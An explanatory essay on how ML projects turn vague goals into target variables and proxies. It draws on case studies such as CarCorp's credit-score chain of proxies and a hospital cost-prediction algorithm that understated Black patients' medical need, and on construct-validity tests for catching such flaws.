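# Problem formulation and root-cause diagnosis in applied machine learning

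## What it means to formulate a problem for machine learning

In machine learning, problem formulation means turning a general goal into a defined task. A machine learning program finds patterns in recorded cases and applies them to new ones, so someone must first decide what it should predict, for whom, from which data, and how the predictions will be used. Root-cause diagnosis means finding out why the problem behind the project exists. A root cause is a cause whose removal or change would prevent the problem, not just relieve its symptoms. For example, a company with falling revenue may ask for a system that picks better sales staff. If revenue is falling because a competitor charges half as much, the system will at best ease a symptom.

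Some writers use "problem formulation" more narrowly. In *AI Thinking*, Newman-Griffis (2024) uses it to mean mapping an application to a known type of task with established methods, and covers the reasons for using AI under a separate heading. The wider sense is more useful here because many of the mistakes happen before anyone picks a type of task.

### From a goal to a decision

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), a paper based on fieldwork with a corporate data science team, opens with the example of hiring. The managers' goal is to hire "good" employees, but a program can't use that goal until "good" has a definite meaning.

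The managers first have to say what kind of person they want. They might want people who are personable, who will keep customers for years, or who are easy to manage. Each of these is a construct, something people care about but cannot observe directly. Managers choose among constructs whenever they describe the person they are looking for, often without noticing.

The next step is to choose the target variable, the quantity that analysts train a model to predict. Its recorded value for a case is that case's label. In an example from Passi and Barocas, an employer wants personable sales staff but struggles to define or measure "personable". The company already keeps sales figures, so the employer comes to define a good employee as the person with the highest predicted sales. Sales are now a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of a construct. Construct validity is how well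 a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture. The validity of sales is open to doubt here, because someone who sells a great deal by misleading customers still gets a high label. Managers and analysts usually choose the target together, and both tend to favour data the company already has.

Analysts then assemble the training data with the help of whoever keeps the records. They decide which years and branches to include and which facts about each applicant to use. They cannot fill some gaps, because applicants the firm turned away have no sales figures. The labels may also have label bias, which is systematic error that differs between groups or situations. For example, if managers have tended to give the richest territories to men, women's sales figures will understate what they can do. Testing the model will not necessarily expose this bias. As Passi and Barocas point out,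 the test cases usually get their labels by the same process as the training cases, so a good score shows only that the model predicts the label.

The objective function is the number that training or selection tries to make as large or as small as possible. A data scientist normally picks it. Write $x_i$ for the facts about employee $i$, $y_i$ for that employee's first-year sales and $f(x_i)$ for the model's prediction. A common choice is to minimise the mean squared error:

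$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

The choice of error measure can change which applicants a model ranks highest. Minimizing squared error pulls each prediction towards the average outcome for similar people, while minimizing absolute error, an equally respectable choice, pulls it towards the median. Suppose one type of applicant always sells 50 units a year, while in a second type nine in ten sell 30 and one in ten sells 300. The averages are 50 and 57, and the medians are 50 and 30. The best possible model under squared error therefore ranks the second type higher, while the best under absolute error ranks the first type higher. The business should decide whether to prefer steady sellers or take a chance on finding an exceptional one, but an analyst who accepts the software's default makes that decision for it.

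The finished model predicts each new applicant's first-year sales. Someone in the company must still decide whether the top ten get offers or only interviews, where to set the cut-off, and when a hiring manager may overrule the ranking. The same forecast could also help decide who gets extra training, and an error that is harmless in one use may be harmful in the other.

The employer began by asking who would be good at the job and ended with a list of people who resemble past high sellers, even though nobody did anything foolish at any step.

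### Causes and aims

The terms so far describe prediction. A company that acts on predictions also needs words for what its actions change.

Suppose the firm coaches new staff who start badly. Their sales at the end of the year then reflect the coaching as well as their own ability. This is decision dependency, where past decisions changed the outcomes recorded in the data. Statisticians describe it using potential outcomes, which are what would happen to a case under each possible decision. Here, $Y(0)$ is an employee's sales without coaching and $Y(1)$ is their sales with it. The treatment effect, $Y(1)-Y(0)$, is the difference the intervention makes. An employee who would have sold 40 units alone and sells 60 with coaching has a treatment effect of 20. The company records the 60 but can never observe the 40, so a model trained on its records will make people like this look like safe hires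 who need no help.

In a given decision, a fundamental objective is something wanted for its own sake, while a means objective is wanted because it helps to achieve another objective. High individual sales are usually a means objective, since the firm wants them for the sake of profit, or perhaps repeat customers. If the top seller's customers all ask for refunds, the firm has met the means objective but not the fundamental one.

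### The right answer to the wrong problem

Statisticians had a name for failures of this sort long before machine learning was common in business. Hypothesis testing has two standard kinds of error, finding an effect that does not exist and missing one that does. In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, Kimball (1957) added a third, giving the right answer to the wrong problem. Kimball drew most of the examples from experience at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

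In one of them, an engineer let particles settle in a liquid and measured, at successive times, what percentage of them exceeded a given diameter. The engineer then brought a busy statistician a list of the nineteen diameters, from 25.6 down to 0.7, explained that the method could not detect anything smaller, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance of the whole distribution, assuming it was normal. The statistician took the diameters for a sample of particles and handed over a paper on normal distributions with one end cut off, and both went away satisfied. But the diameters were fixed by the elapsed time, and the uncertain quantities were the percentages, which called for a different method. The mistake came to light only because one of the engineer's calculations fell far outside the range of a table in the paper.

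In another case, a geneticist wanted to compare the mutations that neutrons and gamma rays cause. Gamma rays made up about 7 per cent of the neutron beam, so the geneticist "corrected" the recorded neutron dose by reducing it by 7 per cent. But the mutation counts still included those that the gamma rays had produced. The statistician fitted two regression lines without asking what the correction was.

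Kimball blames such errors on poor communication, and puts much of the fault on statisticians who do not ask enough questions. He also notes that people hear only about the errors that someone caught. Four anecdotes cannot show how common the error is, and Kimball does not claim that they do.

The idea soon spread beyond statistics. Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, described in 1968 how he too had worked on the wrong problem, and joked that solving the right problem too late might count as an error of the fourth kind. *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind* (Mitroff and Featheringham, 1974) tried to formalize the idea by defining the error as the probability of having solved the wrong problem instead of the right one. The wording imitates the definitions of the first two kinds of error, but the similarity is limited. A statistician can calculate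 the probability of a false alarm because the hypothesis being tested specifies how the data would behave if it were true. There is no comparable basis for calculating how likely an employer is to have picked the wrong problem, and somebody still has to say which problem was the right one.

In Kimball's cases, one more question would have cleared up the misunderstanding. Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, shows that even a client and a statistician who understand each other perfectly may not have a question that data can answer. Hand calls the mapping from the client's domain to a statistical question one of the most difficult parts of an analysis, and holds both parties responsible for it.

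In his simplest example, an English researcher tests two cars of each of two types. The first type's cars run 1 and 4 miles per gallon, an average of 2.5, while both cars of the second type run 2, so the first type appears more efficient. A French researcher expresses the same measurements in gallons per mile. The first type now uses 1 and 0.25, an average of 0.625, against 0.5 for the second, so the second type appears more efficient. Both calculations are correct, but the question "Which type is more efficient?" is incomplete. A driver who has a fixed distance to cover should probably care about gallons per mile, as Hand suggests. Alternatively, one can treat efficiency as a construct and both ratios as proxies that only put cars in the right order, in which case neither ratio should be averaged.

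In a clinical trial of two ulcer drugs, 11 of the 18 patients who completed treatment recovered on the first drug, and 13 of 15 recovered on the second. Another 11 patients in each group had dropped out because of side effects. Counting them as failures changes the figures to 11 of 29 and 13 of 26, which cuts the gap between the drugs from about 26 percentage points to 12. The first calculation measures what the drugs do for people who keep taking them, while the second measures what happens when a doctor prescribes them. An employer faces the same choice in deciding whether "first-year sales" should cover everyone the firm hired or only those who stayed the year.

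In a later column, Hand admits that he was never entirely convinced by the well-known sayings of the statisticians George Box and John Tukey to the effect that the question matters more than the answer. His doubt seems right, because an employer who finds the ideal target variable but predicts it no better than a coin toss has gained very little.

### Diagnosis and values

People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions, usually start instead with the purpose a system is given. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, trace this concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. They also ask which values to encode in AI, and who has the right to decide, when people disagree about values.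 *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the technical task of specification as conveying to a system what its designers would like it to do.

Both ways of putting it tend to take the problem as given. Applied to the hiring model, they lead people to ask whether the model tracks sales, whether it should also weigh fairness, and whether applicants should have a say. These are good questions, but they leave out whether hiring was the cause of the company's trouble.

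The contrast is one of emphasis, since some work on alignment also examines the decisions that come before a model is built. Gabriel and Ghazavi advise technologists to consider early on whether to develop certain technologies at all. Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, criticize researchers for concentrating on single pieces of technology and neglecting the chain of decisions around them. They cite a child welfare agency where a new model estimated risk more accurately than the existing practice, yet caseworkers overruled it more often than its record justified. Better values in the model would not obviously have fixed that problem.

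This suggests that diagnosis should come before specifying values. If the employer's revenue is falling because of its prices, a hiring model can be fair, honest and faithful to its designers' wishes and still be an error of the third kind, because it solves the wrong problem. Further work on the model's values would not correct that error.

Diagnosis may not be free of values either. Raiffa (1982), in *Policy Analysis*, recalls a seminar on where to put firehouses in New York City. A critic objected that the real problem was how to prevent fires, which made it a problem of the city's housing. Others replied that it was really about the distribution of income and the economic system behind it. Each of them may have been right about the causes. Which cause to treat as *the* problem depends not only on facts about fire but also on what the person asking can change and which burdens they are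 willing to impose. A fire department, for example, can move a firehouse. Raiffa thought an analyst could draw a problem's boundary too widely or too narrowly, and that nobody could settle it once and for all before the analysis began.

Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, states the doubt more strongly, claiming that problems do not exist apart from the people who sense and analyse them. Dunn then retells a story that shows how hard it is to hold on to that view. Tenants of an office building complain about slow elevators. Engineers propose more elevators, faster ones or computer control, all of which are too expensive. A junior employee suggests putting mirrors in the lobbies, and the wait no longer seems long because people are no longer bored. Dunn concludes that the engineers had solved the wrong problem and the junior employee the right one. But the elevators are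 as slow as before. Mirrors are the right answer if the problem is the complaints, as a landlord might see it, but a poor answer for a tenant who minds losing ten minutes a day.

*Dialectical Decision Theory*, a paper in *Management Science*, proposes to reduce errors of the third kind by making productive use of conflict over values. On this approach, arguing about values helps people find the right problem, so it cannot wait until they have found it.

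A more modest version of the claim may still hold. Once a company has agreed what would count as an improvement, it can use evidence to find out whether coaching, pricing or hiring would bring it about, and it makes sense to do so before anyone writes an objective function. But Passi and Barocas give a reason to doubt that the agreement can come first. In their view, the goals of a data science project take shape during the work of making it feasible, and people cannot easily separate those goals from the process that produced them.

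## How a general goal becomes a target variable

The employer who settles for sales figures is hypothetical. Passi and Barocas take their main evidence from a real company, a large American e-commerce and media firm where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. One of its subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or little credit history, and sells these "leads" to car dealers.

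### From "lead quality" to a credit score

CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. This goal already contained a diagnosis, because it assumed that bad leads would be the reason dealers left. Passi and Barocas report no test of that assumption, and the discussion went straight to what counted as a good lead.

People disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at salary, while others looked at whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. The whole business team could agree that a good lead brings the dealer business. They took this to depend on whether the person could get a loan, so "quality" became "financeability". This definition left out which car the person wanted, although a dealer who sells only small cars has little use for a customer looking for a truck.

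Dealers have different rules for approving loans, so one may accept a person whom another turns down. The business team and the data scientists therefore decided to predict which dealer was most likely to finance each lead, which made the dealer's decision the new target variable. This was still close to what dealers cared about, but CarCorp had few labels for it. The company handled almost two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers reported which ones they had approved, because they gained little by doing so. The data scientists told the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions. In the meantime, both teams looked for something they could predict from data they already had.

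They settled on credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. Two people of the same age, with the same income and housing costs, can have very different scores, and a dealer may be able to finance only one of them. But under American law, CarCorp could not get a person's exact score from a credit bureau without their consent, and people had no reason to give that consent to a company that does not lend money. Some of CarCorp's partners supplied scores with their leads, but only as ranges and for about 100,000 people, roughly a tenth of the total. The analysts found that these ranges improved their forecasts of who would get a loan, which raised the question of whether machine learning could predict the range for everyone else.

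The partners had divided the scale into different ranges. One used 451–500 and 501–550, for example, and another used 476–525 and 526–575, so a person with a score of 490 got a different label depending on which partner had sold the lead. The business analysts then proposed a single threshold of 500, because market research and word of mouth suggested that people with scores above it were much more likely to get a loan. With that threshold, nobody had to reconcile ranges such as 376–425 and 401–450, since both were below 500. The task was now to sort people into two classes, above 500 and below.

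Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. The credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for financeability, which stood in for lead quality. Each step had a sensible reason, but the small losses add up. Suppose each of the three substitutes correlates at 0.8 with what it replaces, which would be a good result, and the errors at each step are unrelated. The credit score's correlation with lead quality is then only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, before counting the model's own errors.

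### Why the project stopped

The range 476–525 straddles the dividing line of 500, so a person in it could belong to either class. A great many of the leads were in this range, and the data scientist had no reliable labels for them. They were also the leads that mattered most, because a company in this business wants to find the applicants who are just over the line. Attempts to separate them produced models that were at best slightly better than chance.

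The company also knew too little about each person. The team added free tax-office data on incomes and housing by postal area, but it did not help. They considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but the data scientist could not tell without having it whether it would be useful, and the description on the website was not convincing. They did not buy it, and two months later the company halted the project.

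Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, describe what is evidently the same project under different pseudonyms. They add that the data scientist eventually reached 76 per cent "accuracy" by deleting every lead in the 476–525 range. A footnote defines the figure as the share of people placed above 500 who really were above 500. It means little on its own, because if 76 per cent of the remaining leads had scores above 500, a program that put everybody in that class would do just as well. The deletion also made the test easier than real use, where the model would still have to classify people near 500, with unknown accuracy. The business team disliked the numbers, could not follow the explanation of the model, and did not trust it enough even for a pilot.

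The same data scientist had earlier noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month. He thought this was an error and wanted to fix it. His managers stopped him, pointing out that someone with a good salary may have debts or a past bankruptcy. If he had gone ahead, routine data cleaning would have changed which people the project was about.

Afterwards the data scientist blamed the data. A business analyst blamed the problem, because people have good credit for much the same reason but bad credit for thousands of reasons, such as gambling, divorce or past unstable income, few of which appear in the records. The analyst thought a model could tell a score of 750 from one of 450, but CarCorp's applicants nearly all had low scores. This plausibly explains why it was hard to sort people around 500. But Passi and Barocas notice that it does not explain why the company failed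 to improve its leads, so even the post-mortem addressed the proxy instead of the goal. A discount for dealers who reported their decisions might have done more for that goal than any of these models, though it would have taken longer.

The choice of target would also have affected the borrowers. If CarCorp matched leads to dealers, it would send most people to the dealer most likely to finance them, but the matches would reflect the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. With a cut-off at 500, someone with a score of 480 might never reach a dealer, even if some dealers had financed such people before. Passi and Barocas do not say which target is fairer, since the cut-off might also introduce dealers to people they would previously have passed over. The staff did not discuss any of this and chose mostly on the basis of cost and the available data. They could hardly have debated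 what should happen to people with a score of 480 before anyone had proposed a cut-off, which supports Passi and Barocas's doubt that a company can agree on its goals first.

This is one project, which the researchers picked because problem formulation was especially visible in it, although they report similar patterns in others. The interviews may also have missed some disagreement because of the fieldworker's double role. Passi and Jackson say that business staff hesitated to criticize the data science team in front of someone they saw as a member of it.

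### What data scientists want from a target

CarCorp's experience does not seem to be unusual. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Each described choosing a target in a past project and then worked through an invented case. The researchers recruited participants from their own professional networks, interviewed only data scientists, and relied on what participants remembered and chose to tell. The interviews can show how data scientists choose targets and what reasons they give, but fifteen of them cannot show how common each practice is.

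The participants usually started from the data they had, rather than looking for data to fit a definition. They proposed a target, looked for problems with it and changed it until it was good enough or they gave up. Guerdan and colleagues call this bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with whatever is at hand.

The study identifies five criteria that participants tried to satisfy. The first is construct validity, which is how well the target measures what it is meant to measure. In the invented case about emergency patients, one participant objected that a twelve-hour stay may reflect a staff shortage rather than how sick the patient is. Predictive performance is how closely the model's predictions match the recorded outcomes. Simplicity is how easily people can understand the target and keep the system running, and portability is how easily another school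 or clinic could use the same definition. The last criterion, resources, is what it takes to build and maintain the system.

These often conflict. The head of a data science team at an education company considered scoring essays with a model that had several targets, because it promised better validity, but dropped the idea because the extra code was fragile and schools all over the country depended on the system. A data scientist working on a maths tutoring platform could have had better labels if students took more tests, but did not want to take time out of their school year.

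### Five ways to change a target

Guerdan and colleagues describe five strategies for getting from a bad target to an acceptable one. The simplest is piggybacking, or borrowing a formulation from earlier work. The essay-scoring team adopted the usual measure of success in their field, a statistic for agreement with human graders that penalizes large misses much more heavily than small ones. The model that did best on it almost never gave an essay the top mark of six, presumably because a guess nearer the middle is safer. Some students resubmitted their essays 30 to 60 times to try to get a perfect score. The team switched to a measure that left some chance of getting one.

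Composing means combining several outcomes into one target. One participant wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students. School grades alone would not do, because they also reflect what a student knows. The participant therefore fitted a model that predicted each student's grade point average (GPA) from standardized test scores, and used what was left over, the residual:

$$r_i=\text{GPA}_i-\widehat{\text{GPA}}_i$$

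If a student's test scores predict a GPA of 3.4 but the actual GPA is 2.9, the residual is −0.5, and the student counts as having a poor work ethic. While teaching a first-year class, the participant found that students with low scores were more willing to copy homework. The scores also correlated with staying in college and graduating.

Guerdan and colleagues treat these observations as evidence for the measure's validity. They are evidence that it predicts something, but a residual contains everything that affects grades apart from test scores. A student who works nights, looks after a sick parent, attended a school with harsh grading or got lucky on the test will also have a negative residual. The student with the night job might well be more tempted to copy homework and more likely to drop out, so the checks could give the same results even if the measure had nothing to do with work ethic.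 This might not matter much for deciding whom to offer help, but it would matter a great deal to an admissions office that wants hard workers.

Composed targets can also be hard to defend to colleagues. Another participant built a measure of student "engagement" from several outcomes, but engineers and product managers distrusted it whenever it showed that a new feature had not worked. The participant went back to a single outcome that they regarded as hard data.

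Swapping means replacing one outcome with another, as CarCorp did when it switched from dealers' decisions to credit scores. A participant predicting complications of diabetes started with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was more closely related to the blood measurements on file. The relationship was perhaps too close, because those measurements were also closely related to how the outcome was defined. The participant accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a new method, but said it would have been a more serious concern in a clinic.

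In bridging, a measure that is easy to collect stands in for one that is hard to collect, and the few cases that have both serve as a check. The maths tutoring company wanted to know whether rewriting its material had helped weak readers, but had reading scores from only a small fraction of schools. A colleague's work suggested that an early lesson in the software was a good indicator of reading ability. The team trained a model to predict reading scores from how students handled that lesson, compared its predictions with the scores they had, and then used the model to identify weak readers. These students had gained a lot from the new material. The method assumes that schools with reading scores resemble those without.

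Refining a target variable means making small corrections to it. Veterinary medicine had no mature system for classifying diseases like the one for humans, so a participant who needed to identify pets with diabetes had to write the rules. The participant and a vet went through the clinical notes, found animals the rules had misclassified, and revised the rules, repeating this about 20 to 30 times. They stopped when the rules covered the main features of the disease, accepting that about a tenth of the labels would be wrong.

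### The coeliac project

One participant worked on a model to flag patients at a general clinic who might have coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that often goes undiagnosed. The first model predicted test results well, but the participant then realized that only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had been tested. The clinic wanted to use the model on everybody, including patients no doctor had suspected of having the disease, and the team had no test results for that group. The model's high accuracy didn't reveal the problem because the team had both trained and checked it on patients whom doctors had suspected. The team looked for workarounds, found none and gave up.

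Other research suggests they were right to worry. *Symptoms and biomarkers associated with undiagnosed celiac seropositivity* screened stored blood from nearly 17,000 participants in population studies. About 1 per cent had coeliac antibodies but no diagnosis, and their symptoms did not differ significantly from those of matched controls. With only 169 such people, the study could have missed a small difference, but many undiagnosed patients evidently have no symptoms that set them apart.

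Researchers often judge models like these by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Schovsbo, Sachs and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning-based prediction of celiac antibody seropositivity by biochemical test parameters*, used the records of 54,877 people in Copenhagen who had had a coeliac test, and their best AUC was 0.68. They warn that a model built on tested patients will probably confirm doctors' existing testing habits. Their model's most important inputs included tests that doctors order when they are already investigating coeliac disease.

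Dreyfuss, Getz and colleagues (2024), in *A machine learning tool for early identification of celiac disease autoimmunity*, reported much higher AUCs, from 0.77 to 0.86 depending on the type of model. Their cases had antibody levels at least ten times the normal limit, and their controls had no sign of the disease on record. When they also counted anyone with more than twice the normal limit as a case, the best model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.79. The data and methods also differed in other ways, but the definition of cases and controls clearly affects a model's measured performance.

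The abandoned project may have been salvageable. After it ended, the participant, who had trained in machine learning, came across case-control methods, which are standard in biostatistics but which the participant had never studied. Guerdan and colleagues describe these methods as tailor-made for the team's difficulty.

### Why validity gives way first

The participant who devised the work-ethic score would go ahead with a project only if the AUC reached 0.7. Several others had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance. But they relaxed their standards for validity when that made a project simpler or cheaper, or when the stakes seemed low. Guerdan and colleagues think participants treated the two differently because performance is a single number, while validity is a judgement that draws on several kinds of evidence.

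Suppose a team replaces its first target, which gives an AUC of 0.66, with one that gives 0.74. The project now passes, but the higher AUC doesn't show that the model has improved, as it may seem to, because the two figures measure how well it predicts different things. No other number has gone down to show that the new target is further from what the team wanted. After three or four such changes, each defensible, the team may have a target that nobody would have accepted at the start.

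The cut-offs have no scientific basis, according to White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*. They collected 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers and found too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below, as one would expect if researchers kept adjusting their work until it passed. Their list of ways to get over a threshold includes changing the outcome to a proxy, using inputs that are themselves proxies for the outcome, and removing cases that are hard to fit. The diabetes project and CarCorp's deletion of leads are uncomfortably close to items on that list. However, the excess is not evidence of which method anyone used, and some of it may come from running many models and reporting the best.

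Teams can also relax their standards for accuracy. Passi and Jackson followed another project at the same company, this one to predict which customers would cancel a service. A business analyst had hoped for 80 or 90 per cent accuracy, but only about 30 per cent of the customers flagged by the better model left. The data scientists came to play down this figure and supplied a ranked list of customers at risk, on the grounds that some warning was better than none. Analysts probably keep to a cut-off only when a journal or client enforces it, or when they are in the habit of doing so.

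Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams set a minimum standard for every criterion before they start, which would make it harder to lower a standard later without noticing. For validity, however, someone must decide in advance what would count as failing, and the established tests of construct validity do not reduce to one score.

### Planning the measure or using what there is

In the traditional approach to measurement, a researcher defines a construct, designs a way to measure it, and then collects data. For example, someone who wants to study mathematical ability decides what that is, writes a test and gives it to students. Some researchers want machine learning teams to be similarly disciplined and commit to a problem formulation before they train a model, much as scientists preregister a hypothesis.

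Guerdan and colleagues think this would do more harm than good. Most data scientists cannot collect whatever data they need, and they often discover what is wrong with a target only by trying it. The essay-scoring team, for example, had no obvious reason to doubt a well-established measure until students started chasing the top mark. Guerdan and colleagues also argue that limited data leads people to good ideas they would not otherwise have had, and give the reading model as an example. But the person who built that model told them that the team would have collected test scores for everyone instead if it could have had any data it liked.

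The argument for working from available data is strongest when the team can check the model against something outside it. The tutoring company had real reading scores from some schools, and the pet-disease project had a vet who could look at individual cases, so both teams could find out if they were wrong. CarCorp had few dealers' decisions to compare with its credit scores, and the work-ethic project had no independent measure of work ethic. In those projects, further adjustments could make the model fit the label better without making the label a better measure of the goal.

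Such a check can be expensive. The coeliac team needed test results from patients whom no doctor had suspected of having the disease. If about 1 per cent of them had it, testing 5,000 would have found only about fifty cases. A clinic might understandably not want to pay for that, but it could not have learned from its existing records how well the model worked on those patients.

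## How the choice of target decides whom a system serves

CarCorp had little besides credit scores to check its models against, so nobody could say which borrowers the choice of target hurt. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that predicted what patients would cost, which hospitals used to find those who most needed care. They could check its predictions against medical records showing how sick the patients turned out to be.

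### The care programme

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated health problems dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to pick candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year.

Ideally, a hospital would choose the patients whom the programme would help most. That requires estimating each patient's treatment effect, which is hard, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The manufacturer then used total medical spending as a proxy for need. Its model used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict each patient's costs for the current year. The manufacturer deliberately left out race.

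At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 per cent automatically became candidates for the programme. The software prompted doctors to consider it for patients above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

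The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They repeatedly swapped a healthier white patient above the cut-off for a sicker Black patient below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The simulation shows that the gap was large, but it does not predict which patients a better model would select. It never adds a sick white patient whom the algorithm also missed. It also uses health data from the year being predicted, which no hospital would have when selecting patients.

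### Accurate about cost

The algorithm looked fair when judged on cost, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely reasons for the gap, such as transport, jobs and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

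A small example shows why a check against costs cannot reveal this. Suppose a patient's recorded cost $C$ is their need $N$ multiplied by their access to care $A$, where an access of 1 means they get all the care they need:

$$C = N \times A$$

Two patients each have a need of 10, but one has access of 1.0 and the other 0.7, so their costs are 10 and 7. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least 8, and the model predicts cost with zero error, the programme admits the first patient and turns away the second. More data would not help, because a model trained on a million such patients would still predict 7 for the second. Random label errors tend to average out over many patients, but label bias does not, because it always understates the need of the same people.

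In terms of need, the cut-off is $N \ge 8/A$, because a patient below that level does not reach a cost of 8. The threshold is 8 for someone with full access and about 11.4 for someone with an access of 0.7, who must therefore be 43 per cent sicker to get the same help. A hospital that ranks patients by cost applies this rule in practice, even though no hospital would write it into its admissions policy. A proxy can in this way bring a value judgement into a model without anyone having made it.

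### The same data with other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The first predicted total costs, the second avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
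|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label. Obermeyer and colleagues emphasize that all three performed reasonably well on every outcome, while the share of Black patients among those selected nearly doubled. That emphasis is fair, but the choice of label still involved a tradeoff. The patients the chronic-conditions model picked accounted for about a quarter less of the hospital's spending than those the cost model picked, which would matter to a manager who wanted to find expensive patients.

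Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected the scores only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the difference does not reflect doctors' judgement alone.

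When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

### Testing a target

Tests that social scientists use to judge their measures might have caught the problem before hospitals used the model. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) adapt a set of these tests in *Measurement and Fairness*. The first is for reliability, which means that a measure gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. They cite an experienced New York teacher whose "effectiveness" score went from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year. Reliability was probably not the main concern with the hospital model,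 because medical costs are recorded carefully.

They then describe seven kinds of construct validity. Face validity requires only that the results look plausible. Cost passes, because sick people tend to cost more. Content validity requires that people agree on what the construct means, and that the measure includes the right ingredients and combines them properly. Cost fails because it reflects access to care as well as health. Someone could have worked this out without any data.

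Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that those other measures must themselves be sound, because measures with a shared flaw will agree with each other. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so agreement among them would not have shown that they measured the intended construct.

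A measure lacks discriminant validity if it picks up something it shouldn't. Jacobs and Wallach see such a failure because only 18 per cent of the selected patients were Black, and they would expect more given the poorer health of Black Americans. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because only about 12 per cent of the hospital's sample was Black. The comparison of patients with equal scores is much stronger evidence. It belongs under predictive validity, which is how well a measure predicts related facts that went into neither the measure nor the model. Patients with the same expected costs should have been about equally sick, but they were not.

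A measure has hypothesis validity if it supports what researchers already have good reason to believe. If cost accurately measured need, a Black patient would need $1,801 less care a year than a white patient with just as many illnesses, which is hard to believe. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the measure. Here, healthier patients got help ahead of sicker ones.

Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, are less confident in such tests. They argue that a conventional validity check would have cleared the algorithm, because cost is a good measure of how much care people use. The disagreement is partly about which construct to test. Several of Jacobs and Wallach's tests expose the problem if the developers define the construct as "need", but cost may pass them all if they define it as "use of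 care". Adebamowo and colleagues therefore want reviewers to ask whether the construct is the right one. One of their ten questions is whether a proxy could reflect access, cost, referral or workflow instead of the intended clinical construct.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test for discriminant validity. The developer names at least one acceptable outcome and one that the model should not be predicting, such as race. The model passes if there is good evidence that it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the forbidden one. In a university admissions example, a model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but not when it was race. Failing is inconclusive, but Coston says that developers who cannot establish validity should return to problem formulation. Adjusting the model for fairness instead would leave the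 task itself unexamined.

The hospital's algorithm might well have passed this test. It presumably predicted high costs much better than it predicted race, so a developer who listed cost as an acceptable outcome would have found nothing wrong. The test works only if someone has already questioned the proxy.

### When more information makes a model worse

Giving a model every available feature can make it worse when the label is biased, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Data scientists commonly do this because they expect useful information to improve the model and useless information to do no harm.

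For the two patients with a need of 10, a model given both need and access predicts costs of 10 and 7. A model given only need predicts the average, 8.5, for both, so both clear the cut-off of 8. The smaller model has a higher mean squared error against cost (2.25 instead of 0) but a lower one against need (2.25 instead of 4.5).

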